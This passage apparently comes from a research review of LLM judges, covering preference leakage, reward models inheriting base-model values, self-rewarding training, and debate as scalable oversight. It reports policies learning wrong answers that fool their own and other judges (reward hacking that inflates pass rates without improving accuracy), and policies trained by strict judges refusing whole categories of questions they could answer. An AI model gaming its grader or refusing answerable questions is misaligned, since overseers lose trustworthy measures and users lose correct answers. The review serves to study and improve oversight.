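Only the last remedy, contextual calibration, made much difference. It needs an extra set of comparisons, similar to those in the evaluation, to estimate the bias. Paraphrasing was supposed to remove the stylistic resemblance between the judge and the student, so its failure suggests that the preference depends on more than wording. It may also depend on structure and choice of content, which paraphrasing could leave intact.

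This test may not have measured preference leakage at all. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The appendix describes pairs with one answer from GPT-4 itself and one from such a student. If the appendix is right, the error bias would measure GPT-4's preference for its own answers. The error bias can also be positive without favouritism. If the target's wins are clear and its opponent's are narrow, even an impartial judge will make more mistakes on the opponent's wins.

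### The evidence from a real leaderboard

Li and colleagues also looked for preference leakage on public leaderboards. They compared the rankings of the 41 models that appear on both AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote. AlpacaEval ranked the three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT text, an average of 1.33 places higher than Arena did. It ranked the judge itself, a GPT-4 preview model, one place higher. The researchers concluded that preference leakage has a substantial effect on real leaderboards, even larger than that of self-preference.

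The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The average of 1.33 places comes from a total of four places across three closely related models, and the comparison with self-preference uses a single model that had little room to rise. The paper does not report how far the unrelated models moved, so readers cannot tell whether a shift of one or two places is unusual. The two leaderboards also use different questions, and a judge that favors long answers could move a model up for reasons unrelated to its teacher. If Vicuna's training text came from an older GPT model, the relation would most resemble that in the different-series test, where the score was only 2.8%.

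### A test with newer models

The teacher models in Li's experiments date from 2024. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, looked for the same effect in newer models while building a coach for dental hygiene students. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback and used up to 3,800 of them to train two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then graded the two small models' feedback on the remaining 200 scenarios for correctness, safety and five other qualities.

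The researchers reasoned that if Claude favoured students trained on its own family's text, the marks it gave should rise relative to GPT's as the students learned from more of that text. They compared students trained on 1,000 examples with students trained on 3,800. On correctness, marked from 0 to 1, the amount by which Claude's marks exceeded GPT's grew by 0.109 for the Qwen student but shrank by 0.053 for the Granite student. None of the seven qualities showed the predicted change in both students.

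This is weak evidence against preference leakage. Claude wrote all the training text at both sizes, so the teacher's share never changed, and 1,000 examples may already be enough to teach a style. Neither student had a counterpart trained on another model's text, so favouritism is hard to separate from general leniency. Claude's correctness marks were the third highest of five judges for both students, which shows no obvious inflation, and Claude was the strictest judge on faithfulness.

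To mark correctness and completeness, DeShong and colleagues gave every judge Claude's original feedback as the reference answer, so even an unrelated judge might have rewarded a student for resembling Claude. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which trained small models to summarise and label articles, avoids this by having judges check the output against the full article, not the teacher's answer. It also keeps models from the teacher's and student's families off the panel. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to supervise training and another to evaluate the result. The two judges still shared what the paper calls a "worldview", so using different models for the two roles does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

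## When the judge supplies the training reward

A judge can influence a contestant without writing any of its training data, because a contestant trained on the judge's scores learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. A judge related to the contestant might overrate the mistakes the contestant already makes. It might also train that contestant better than an unrelated judge would.

### Reward models from the policy's own lineage

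Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so, like any other judge, it belongs to a model family. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reward model should come from the same family as the policy, the model being trained. They trained reward models from different base models and on different preference data, scored them on a benchmark they had built, and then used 17 of them to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

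The untrained policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The table shows 14 runs. The other three used deliberately poor reward models, the worst of which lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | Runs | Reward model's benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 64.8–68.7 | 59.8–60.4 |
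| Tulu | Skywork | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 1 | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 2 | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 |

The reward models built from Llama scored highest on the benchmark but produced the weakest policies, one of which barely improved on the untrained model.

Mismatched prompts could also explain the result. The policy trained on prompts from the Tulu preference data, and a reward model trained only on the Skywork data might score answers to those prompts inaccurately. In the third row, the policies ended two or three points lower even though the reward models were built from Tulu, which suggests that the mismatch does some harm. But a mismatch cannot explain the fourth row, where the Llama reward model was trained on the Tulu data. Two reward models built from Tulu used the same data, learning rate and number of passes, and the policy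 scored 59.5 and 60.3 with them, compared with 56.4 with the one built from Llama.

The Llama reward models were better than the Tulu ones at judging the untrained policy's answers. When Malik and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers, the Llama models' picks had average task scores of 54.7 to 56.4, compared with at most 53.8 for the Tulu models. The trouble with the Llama models appeared only when training used their scores over many rounds, and the experiments don't isolate the reason.

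This test of relatedness is narrow because Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues left out more distant families because combining models that split text into different tokens is complicated. Only three runs used a Llama base, though the gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty for drift. The base also affects a reward model's skill, whatever the policy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 bases and reported gains of up to 14% on an earlier benchmark from replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size. In the PPO runs, however, the more skilful reward models did worse, so a lack of skill does not explain the result.

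Malik and colleagues had the same reward models rank answers by eight models to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked answers from their own base models or related models somewhat higher than other reward models did. This preference matters little while the policy writes every answer, but it could distort a later comparison between the policy and a model from another family.

### Values that come from the base model

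Models built on the same base also share its leanings on matters of taste. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had the models score single words as answers to 54 variations of two questions, about the best and the worst thing in the world. The words came from lists that psychologists had validated. Some concern agency, or individual goals (success, ability), and others concern communion, or relationships (friends, love).

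When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were moderate, with a lot of overlap: the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

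To find out where this came from, Christian and colleagues compared the language models underneath. Training with a penalty for drift multiplies the starting model's probability for an answer by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward. Working backwards, one can treat the difference between any two models as the reward that would turn one into the other. If the first model gives a word probability p and the second gives it q, their score for the word is

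score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the result. If Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.1 and Llama with probability 0.5, the score is 0.3 × log 5, or about 0.48. In the actual comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

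The researchers then trained their own reward models from these two bases, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed only during the first third of training. More data helped, but substantially reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Another team's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

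These experiments used one-word answers and trained no policies, so they show a difference in the reward but not how much of it a policy would learn. In principle, a related reward model should entrench the base model's values, because the reward and the penalty for drift both favour them. A reward model from another family would pull the policy towards a different set of values, so it would not be neutral either.

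*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has some evidence on whether a judge's traits reach the policy through its scores. In one setting, the trait was a preference between a warbler and a slug. The researchers estimated which way the scores would push the starting policy's preference. When the judge shared the policy's model, the scores pushed towards the trait in all 16 runs. On the same answers, scores from a judge of another family pushed against it in 13 of 16. Both effects were weak, with correlations of about 0.1, and the push from the other family's judge reversed by the end of training. A judge with the same origin as the policy seems to pass on its traits more consistently.

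### Training a model on its own verdicts

In the self-rewarding training of 2024, the judge and the policy were the same model, which learned from its own scores. The method is attractive because it needs no labels and no second model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, cites later work by Simonds and colleagues in which models improved with rewards they had assigned themselves. All such methods assume that a model's verdict is a usable guide to whether an answer is right.

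Zhou tested the assumption on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with an answer key. In each round, the model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then judged them without seeing the key. Where it accepted one answer and rejected another, Zhou used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the accepted one. The model had to give a final answer and a brief trace of its working, with its longer reasoning switched off, which left plenty of errors for the judge to catch.

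After two rounds of training, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions. Averaged over three runs, the share of its own answers that the model accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but its accuracy had barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.20. Anyone relying on the judge would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy.

The difference between the pass rate and the accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Then

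gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones, so the gap was

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51

In one of the three runs, training raised the false-positive rate to 90.6% and left the false-negative rate at 3.5%. The gap became

0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 ≈ 0.72

The average over all three runs was slightly higher, at 0.74. About 70% of the final gap therefore existed before the model had trained on any of its own verdicts. The judge was poor from the start, and training made the policy better at producing the errors that the judge missed.

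Two controls support this reading. In the first, Zhou kept the original judge fixed and showed it answers from before and after training. It accepted more of the later wrong answers, so the answers had changed and not just the judge. The wrong answers it accepted were also shorter than before, so padding can't explain the increase. In the second, Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three points.

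### When the model may reason

Under this formula, the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, even if the judge accepts every wrong answer. There is therefore little room to inflate the score of a policy that is usually right.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B model, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| GSM8K, 8B model, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
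| GSM-Plus maths, 4B model, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| TruthfulQA, 4B model | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Allowing the model to reason reduced the gap to 0.086, although that result comes from a single run. The judge was still unreliable, accepting 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer wrong answers. On TruthfulQA the judge was slightly too strict.

The large headline gap is therefore partly a product of the restricted format, which Zhou presents as a way of creating errors to study. Harder tasks produce errors without the restriction. Reasoning freely, Qwen3-1.7B solved 30% of a set of recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench and had a gap of 0.275 before any training. Zhou then had the model write 16 programs for each problem and kept one that it accepted, if there was one. The gap rose to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from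 27% to 29%. Selecting a model's answers by its own verdicts can thus have much the same effect as training it on those verdicts.

The outcome also varies from run to run. Zhou repeated the maths experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, it did not rise.

### Errors that fool other judges

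If the policy had learned to exploit a quirk of its own judging, an unrelated judge should reject its wrong answers. Zhou had four other models judge the 4B policy's answers from before and after training. Because some judges were lenient from the start, the last column of the table gives the fall in each judge's rejection rate for wrong answers as a proportion of its rate before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Fall in rejection rate |
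|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 17% |

The policy's own judge lost the most, but model family does not predict how much the other judges lost. Gemma, which is from a different family, lost proportionally more than the two larger Qwen models, and Llama lost much less. An evaluator who distrusted the self-judge and brought in Gemma would have seen the pass rate rise from about 81% to 93%, even though the maths did not improve.

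The results from the three Qwen judges suggest that a more capable judge helps. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found the same across 12 pairs of judge and policy. "Hacking" here means raising the judge's score without doing the task better. More accurate judges were hacked less severely (rank correlation −0.69), and within a model family the larger judge was harder to hack. But Zhou's 14B judge still accepted three quarters of the wrong answers.

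Zhou next formed a panel of one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma judge, which accepted an answer only if all three did. After training, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. The 55% figure was the lowest of three runs, which averaged 65%.

Most of the panel's failure comes from the judges' individual errors, since each judge alone accepted more than half of the wrong answers. If the three had erred independently, the panel would still have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 of the wrong answers, or 47%. The remaining eight points reflect their tendency to accept the same wrong answers. Zhou explains these shared errors with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers look more plausible, all the judges accept more of them, and no way of combining their votes can undo that.

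When the panel supplied the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Training the Qwen policy against the Llama judge alone left a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 for the self-judge on the same 128 test questions. Some of that improvement may come from Llama's strictness rather than from its being a different model from the policy.

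### Answering before judging

Zhou got the same judge, Qwen3-4B, to accept far fewer wrong answers by changing its task. Zhou first told it to solve each problem before scoring the answer, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if they matched. The policy's answer was visible to the judge throughout. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers.

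A limit on the judge's errors explains why this can work. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B got 93% of these problems right when it solved them without seeing the policy's answer, so it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 71.9%, which means it was not solving the problems independently as instructed. Zhou calls this anchoring on the answer shown. Anchoring may not be the whole cause, because the two conditions also reach a verdict differently, one by a score and the other by an exact match. The ordinary judge was also limited to 256 tokens per reply, which left little room to work through a problem.

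Zhou also used the judge's independent solutions as the training reward, so the judge never saw the policy's answer. Over three runs, this reward credited none of about 380 wrong answers to the test questions. It prevented inflation but left the policy's accuracy in maths roughly unchanged.

The judge must be able to solve the task, which was easy in this experiment's setup. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy, when it had to use the restricted format. On the programming problems, where the policy had no such restriction, committing to a solution first reduced the 8B judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227. For the 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. The method also needs answers that a program can match, and Zhou leaves extending it to open-ended writing for future work.

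### Which errors reach new questions

A wrong reward does limited damage if the policy learns it only for the question where it occurred. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined this in 814 training runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The policies answered short factual questions or said that they did not know. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the policy was right more than half the time. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 different test questions.

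The graders included an answer key, five open-weight judges about the same size as the policies, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. None of the five open-weight judges belonged to the Llama family, so a shared model family cannot explain any effect they had on the Llama policy. These judges saw the question and the policy's answer but not the correct answer.

Yue and Vance first compared how often a policy's training judge and the other judges accepted the policy's wrong answers. The training judge accepted them 34 percentage points more often than the others did on the training questions, but 3 points more often on new questions. The policy had mostly memorised which wrong answers its training judge would accept for particular training questions.

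A grader with no pattern in its errors gave the same result. It used a fixed formula to reward an arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

This affects how to detect the problem. If an evaluator reused the training questions and the training judge, the policy would look far better than it was, whether or not the policy and judge were related. Most of that advantage would disappear on new questions, even with the same judge.

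Correct verdicts carried over to new questions just as poorly. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with untrained ones that took 32 answers to each question and declined to answer the questions where those answers agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key or with Sonnet were no better at choosing which new questions to answer. They learned enough from the graders to correct about one answer in a hundred.

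### Giving up a whole kind of question

Errors that follow a pattern the policy can recognise affect training differently. At their usual settings, the judges accepted too many wrong answers, and the policies trained with them never learned to admit ignorance. Yue and Vance tried making the judges stricter by raising each one's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

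At the stricter setting, the Qwen judge rejected many answers that it rated as probably correct, and it did so more often for some kinds of question than for others. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of the correct answers. After training, Llama declined to answer 98% of the questions about other former states whose capitals it had known, but only 1% of those about present-day states.

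When Yue and Vance prevented Llama from saying that it did not know, it could still correctly name 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

To test whether those twelve verdicts were the cause, the researchers copied the Mistral judge's rejections into a fixed grader and then set the twelve by hand. The table shows how many known capitals of former states the policies refused to give on new questions.

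| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, but the effect is very large given that at most twelve of 750 verdicts changed. Strictness has its own drawback, as the first row shows. With a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, the same change raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

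The policies also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with this judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

Standard measures would miss this because the strict judges concentrated refusals on certain kinds of question without increasing the total. Policies trained by these judges refused 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. A further test on 2,569 new questions showed that questions asking what country a place was in were also affected. The untrained Llama had answered some of these correctly and almost without variation. Llama policies trained by strict judges refused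 83% of those, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

A panel did not prevent the loss, because its members tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The Llama policy trained with this panel refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals, and the Qwen policy refused 85%. The panel was better than its individual members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a more lenient panel might do less harm. By Yue and Vance's count, it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, but they did not train a policy with it.

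### A model rewarded by its own majority vote

If the grader's knowledge hardly transfers to new questions, the policy may not need a knowledgeable grader. Yue and Vance computed the reward without labels or a judge. They sampled 32 answers from the untrained policy for each training question. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded the policy only for admitting it didn't know.

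The measure of success was a true reward from 0 to 100, on which declining to answer earned 50. Training on the policy's own vote scored 0.2 points below training on the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above), averaged over two policies and three sets of questions. The two policies declined to answer for only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known.

That near-tie slightly overstates how well the vote performed. The vote beat the answer key on one of the three sets, NQ-open, where the key's reference strings were so narrow that it rejected more than a third of correct answers. On the other two sets, the vote averaged 1.2 points below the key. Most of that shortfall came from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the policy was overconfident. Its answers were right only half the time when 29 of 32 agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded many errors. A threshold of 27 fixed this,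 but finding that threshold requires a sample of questions with known answers.

Policies trained with better graders still scored higher than the vote, by an average of 2.0 points with Sonnet as the judge and 3.1 points with a judge that could see the reference answer.

### When a model can grade itself

Self-grading failed badly for Zhou but worked almost as well as an answer key for Yue and Vance. The difference is when the standard was set. Zhou's self-judge read each new answer and decided whether it looked right, so the policy could increase its reward by making its errors look better. Yue and Vance fixed the majority answers before training, so the policy's later answers could not change them. In Zhou's successful remedy, the judge also produces its own answer before making any comparison. A model can apparently supply its own reward safely if the answers it is grading cannot influence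 the standard.

A fixed vote cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. If 25 of 32 answers name the wrong city, training rewards the model for naming that city. The vote can teach the model to be cautious where its answers differ, which was the skill Yue and Vance were measuring, but it would be much less useful for teaching a model something new.

The studies also differ on whether rewarded errors spread. In Yue and Vance's runs, accepted wrong answers stayed mostly with their own questions, but Zhou's policy produced more convincing errors on questions it had never practised. The length and form of the answers may explain the difference. Yue and Vance's policies replied in a few words, while Zhou's also showed its working, which offers more ways to persuade a judge on any question. Yue and Vance did find that form carried over. When a grader rewarded long answers, long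 answers spread to new questions in all eight runs. They also used a stronger penalty for drift than Zhou did, and in runs without it their policies changed many more of their answers.

A judge's resemblance to the policy is probably not the main danger during training. After training, Zhou's policy fooled Gemma slightly more often than it fooled itself, and the judges whose rewards led Llama to give up a category came from other families. Relatedness matters more when it makes the judge overlook errors the policy already makes, or passes on the base model's values, but neither study measured those effects separately. Both studies also used questions with short, known answers. Yue and Vance tried one task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so the experiment could not show whether the model would give up a category of requests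 as it had given up the capitals.

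## When a debate judge is related to the debaters

Having the judge commit to an answer before judging works only if the judge can solve the task. Debate is meant for harder cases, where the two debating models are more capable or better informed than the judge. The 2018 proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge can follow the dispute even if it couldn't answer the question alone. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

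*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported an early success for debate. Copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated questions about short stories that they could read and the judges could not, although a program checked the debaters' quotations. Model judges chose the right one of two answers 48% of the time on their own and 76% of the time after a debate. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

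### When self-preference cancels

The Bradley-Terry formula shows what cancels and what does not. Let t be the advantage that the arguments give the correct answer, and p the judge's own lean towards that answer before the debate. Let f_c and f_w be any favour the judge shows the authors of the correct and the wrong side. With σ(x) again standing for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

P(judge picks the correct answer) = σ(t + p + f_c − f_w)

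If both debaters are copies of one model, f_c equals f_w and the two cancel. If t is 1.10 and the judge has no lean of its own, it then picks the correct answer 75% of the time, however strongly it favors the debaters' style.

If the debaters come from different families and the judge adds 0.41 for its relative, the judge is right 82% of the time when its relative argues for the correct answer and 67% when its relative argues for the wrong one. The average is 74%, almost the same as before. Overall accuracy can therefore hide family preference, and experimenters have to make the debaters swap sides to detect it.

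A debate between copies does not remove the judge's own lean, p. If the judge leans towards the wrong answer by 1.5, its accuracy falls from 75% to 40%. This lean is especially likely to cause errors when the debaters share it, because one copy must then argue for a correct answer that it does not believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, so t would probably fall along with p. Consistent with this, debaters in the GPT-4 Turbo experiments often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Conceding helps the judge when the model knows the truth but could mislead the judge when the model is mistaken.

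A related judge may also lean towards the answer its model family would give. This matters most in open debate, where one debater defends the answer it would choose and the other must argue against that answer. If the judge is the same model and has the same information, its own answer before the debate will usually match the first debater's, even when that answer is wrong.

### One set of debates before three judges

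The 2024 experiments also included a tournament between different models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo later judged the same transcripts. Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters swapped sides, so a judge that was always right would give each debater a win rate of exactly 50%. A debater wins more than half the time if the judge is more accurate when that debater defends the truth than when its opponent does, and the excess over 50% is half the difference between the two accuracies.

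The table averages the matches between GPT and Claude debaters, six in each row.

| Debater whose win rate is shown | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, against Claude 2.1 | 55.2% | 52.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, against Claude models | 40.1% | 44.2% | 33.4% |

In the first row, the GPT-4 Turbo judge scored its own copy 2.5 points lower than the Claude judge did, and it gave the lower score in five of the six matches. Family preference would have had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that many debaters wrote several arguments and let GPT-4 Turbo select the most persuasive, which may have tailored Claude's arguments to the GPT-4 judge. But the gap was nearly the same in the one match without any selection, where the score was 60.7% from the Claude judge and 58.2% from GPT-4 Turbo.

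GPT-3.5 Turbo does appear to favour itself in the second row, but lack of skill could explain this, since near-random verdicts pull a weak debater's win rate up towards 50%. Its verdicts were also the closest to even in ten matches between Claude models, where it had no relative to favour. The winner's rate differed from 50% by an average of 3.9 points with GPT-3.5 as judge, 5.8 with Claude and 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's weaker relative had its lowest win rate when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

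The judge's skill also mattered more than its relation to the debaters when copies of one model debated each other. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges on every debater's matches, including those between copies of Claude. The researchers found no clear sign in the final rankings that judges favoured debaters built on their own model.

### Gemini models as judges of Gemini

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, varied the judge while Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides. In some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In what they called closed tasks, such as maths, logic and general knowledge, the judge and debaters had the same information. The table compares each judge's accuracy on the closed tasks after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

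| Judge | Relation to the debaters | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Same model | Less accurate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Same family | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| GPT-3.5 | Unrelated | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemma 7B | Same developer | Less accurate |

Only GPT-3.5, the judge unrelated to the debaters, clearly gained. The fairest comparison in the table is with Pro 1.0, which was about as good a judge, but a p-value below 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and above it for Pro 1.0 does not show that the two judges differed from each other. The other two results have simpler explanations. Gemma was the weakest judge and may have been unable to follow the arguments, while Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, which had no information that it lacked.

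Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates that Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater, a copy of the judge, had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Where it had, the judge weighed the arguments badly, and a blind spot shared by all copies of the model would not explain the error.

They also ran debates between different models, with Pro 1.5 and Pro 1.0 as judges. Both rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability suggested, and the researchers speculated that the Gemini judges favored models from their own family. No outside judge rated those debates, so GPT-3.5 may simply have debated badly. It also lost most of its matches in the other tournament, even with GPT judges.

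### Claude debaters and newer judges

The most useful recent data come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life, with the order of the arguments swapped to make 200 debates. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The first choice measures p directly, whereas earlier experiments estimated it from a separate test. These are the results for six of the judges, with no beliefs added to their instructions.

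| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (related) | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o began with nearly equal accuracy, but Sonnet, which is related to the debaters, ended with the lowest. This would be expected if related models share the debaters' errors or find their false arguments especially convincing. But Sonnet is the only related judge, and its drop, about a dozen verdicts, was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Gemma's accuracy fell much more, even though it is unrelated to the debaters.

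Carro and colleagues suspect that Sonnet was too close to Opus in ability to benefit. That explanation fits poorly with the result for GPT-5.2, which is newer than Sonnet and gained the most. Sonnet also did worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. Self-preference does not cancel out in consultancy, because only one model argues, but no unrelated judge took part in those sessions for comparison.

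The researchers also told judges to adopt a general belief about each topic, either true or false (for example, that supersonic airliners never existed). Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Unrelated judges did not reliably do better. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. An initial belief can evidently outweigh the debaters' arguments, whichever model family the judge belongs to. Part of the effect may come from judges following instructions, since they were told to keep to an assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

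Adding beliefs does not always harm a judge's performance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of human participants. According to Carro and colleagues, those judges outperformed both the people and judges without personas. They suggest the two results may differ because the assigned beliefs override a model's prior knowledge to different degrees.

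People gained more from the Opus debates than most of the models did, with their accuracy rising from 41.3% to 57.6%. Larger panels of models helped little. When seven copies of Sonnet discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In mixed panels of seven drawn from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of families.

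### Related judges that benefited

Debate can work even when the judge is related to the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same developer. The debater wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of the debater, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts compared with consultancy in three of the five pairs. Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, rose by 14.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, and 7.3 or 14.0 for a pair of Qwen models, depending on the prompt.

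The other pairs, one from Qwen and one from OpenAI's gpt-oss series, gained nothing from debate. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic has knowledge the judge lacks and the judge checks the critic's claims. Since all five judges were related to the debaters, the experiment cannot show whether unrelated judges would have gained more. Also, because the critic is not assigned a side, it will agree with the proposer when it shares the proposer's mistake, and the judge will see no objection.

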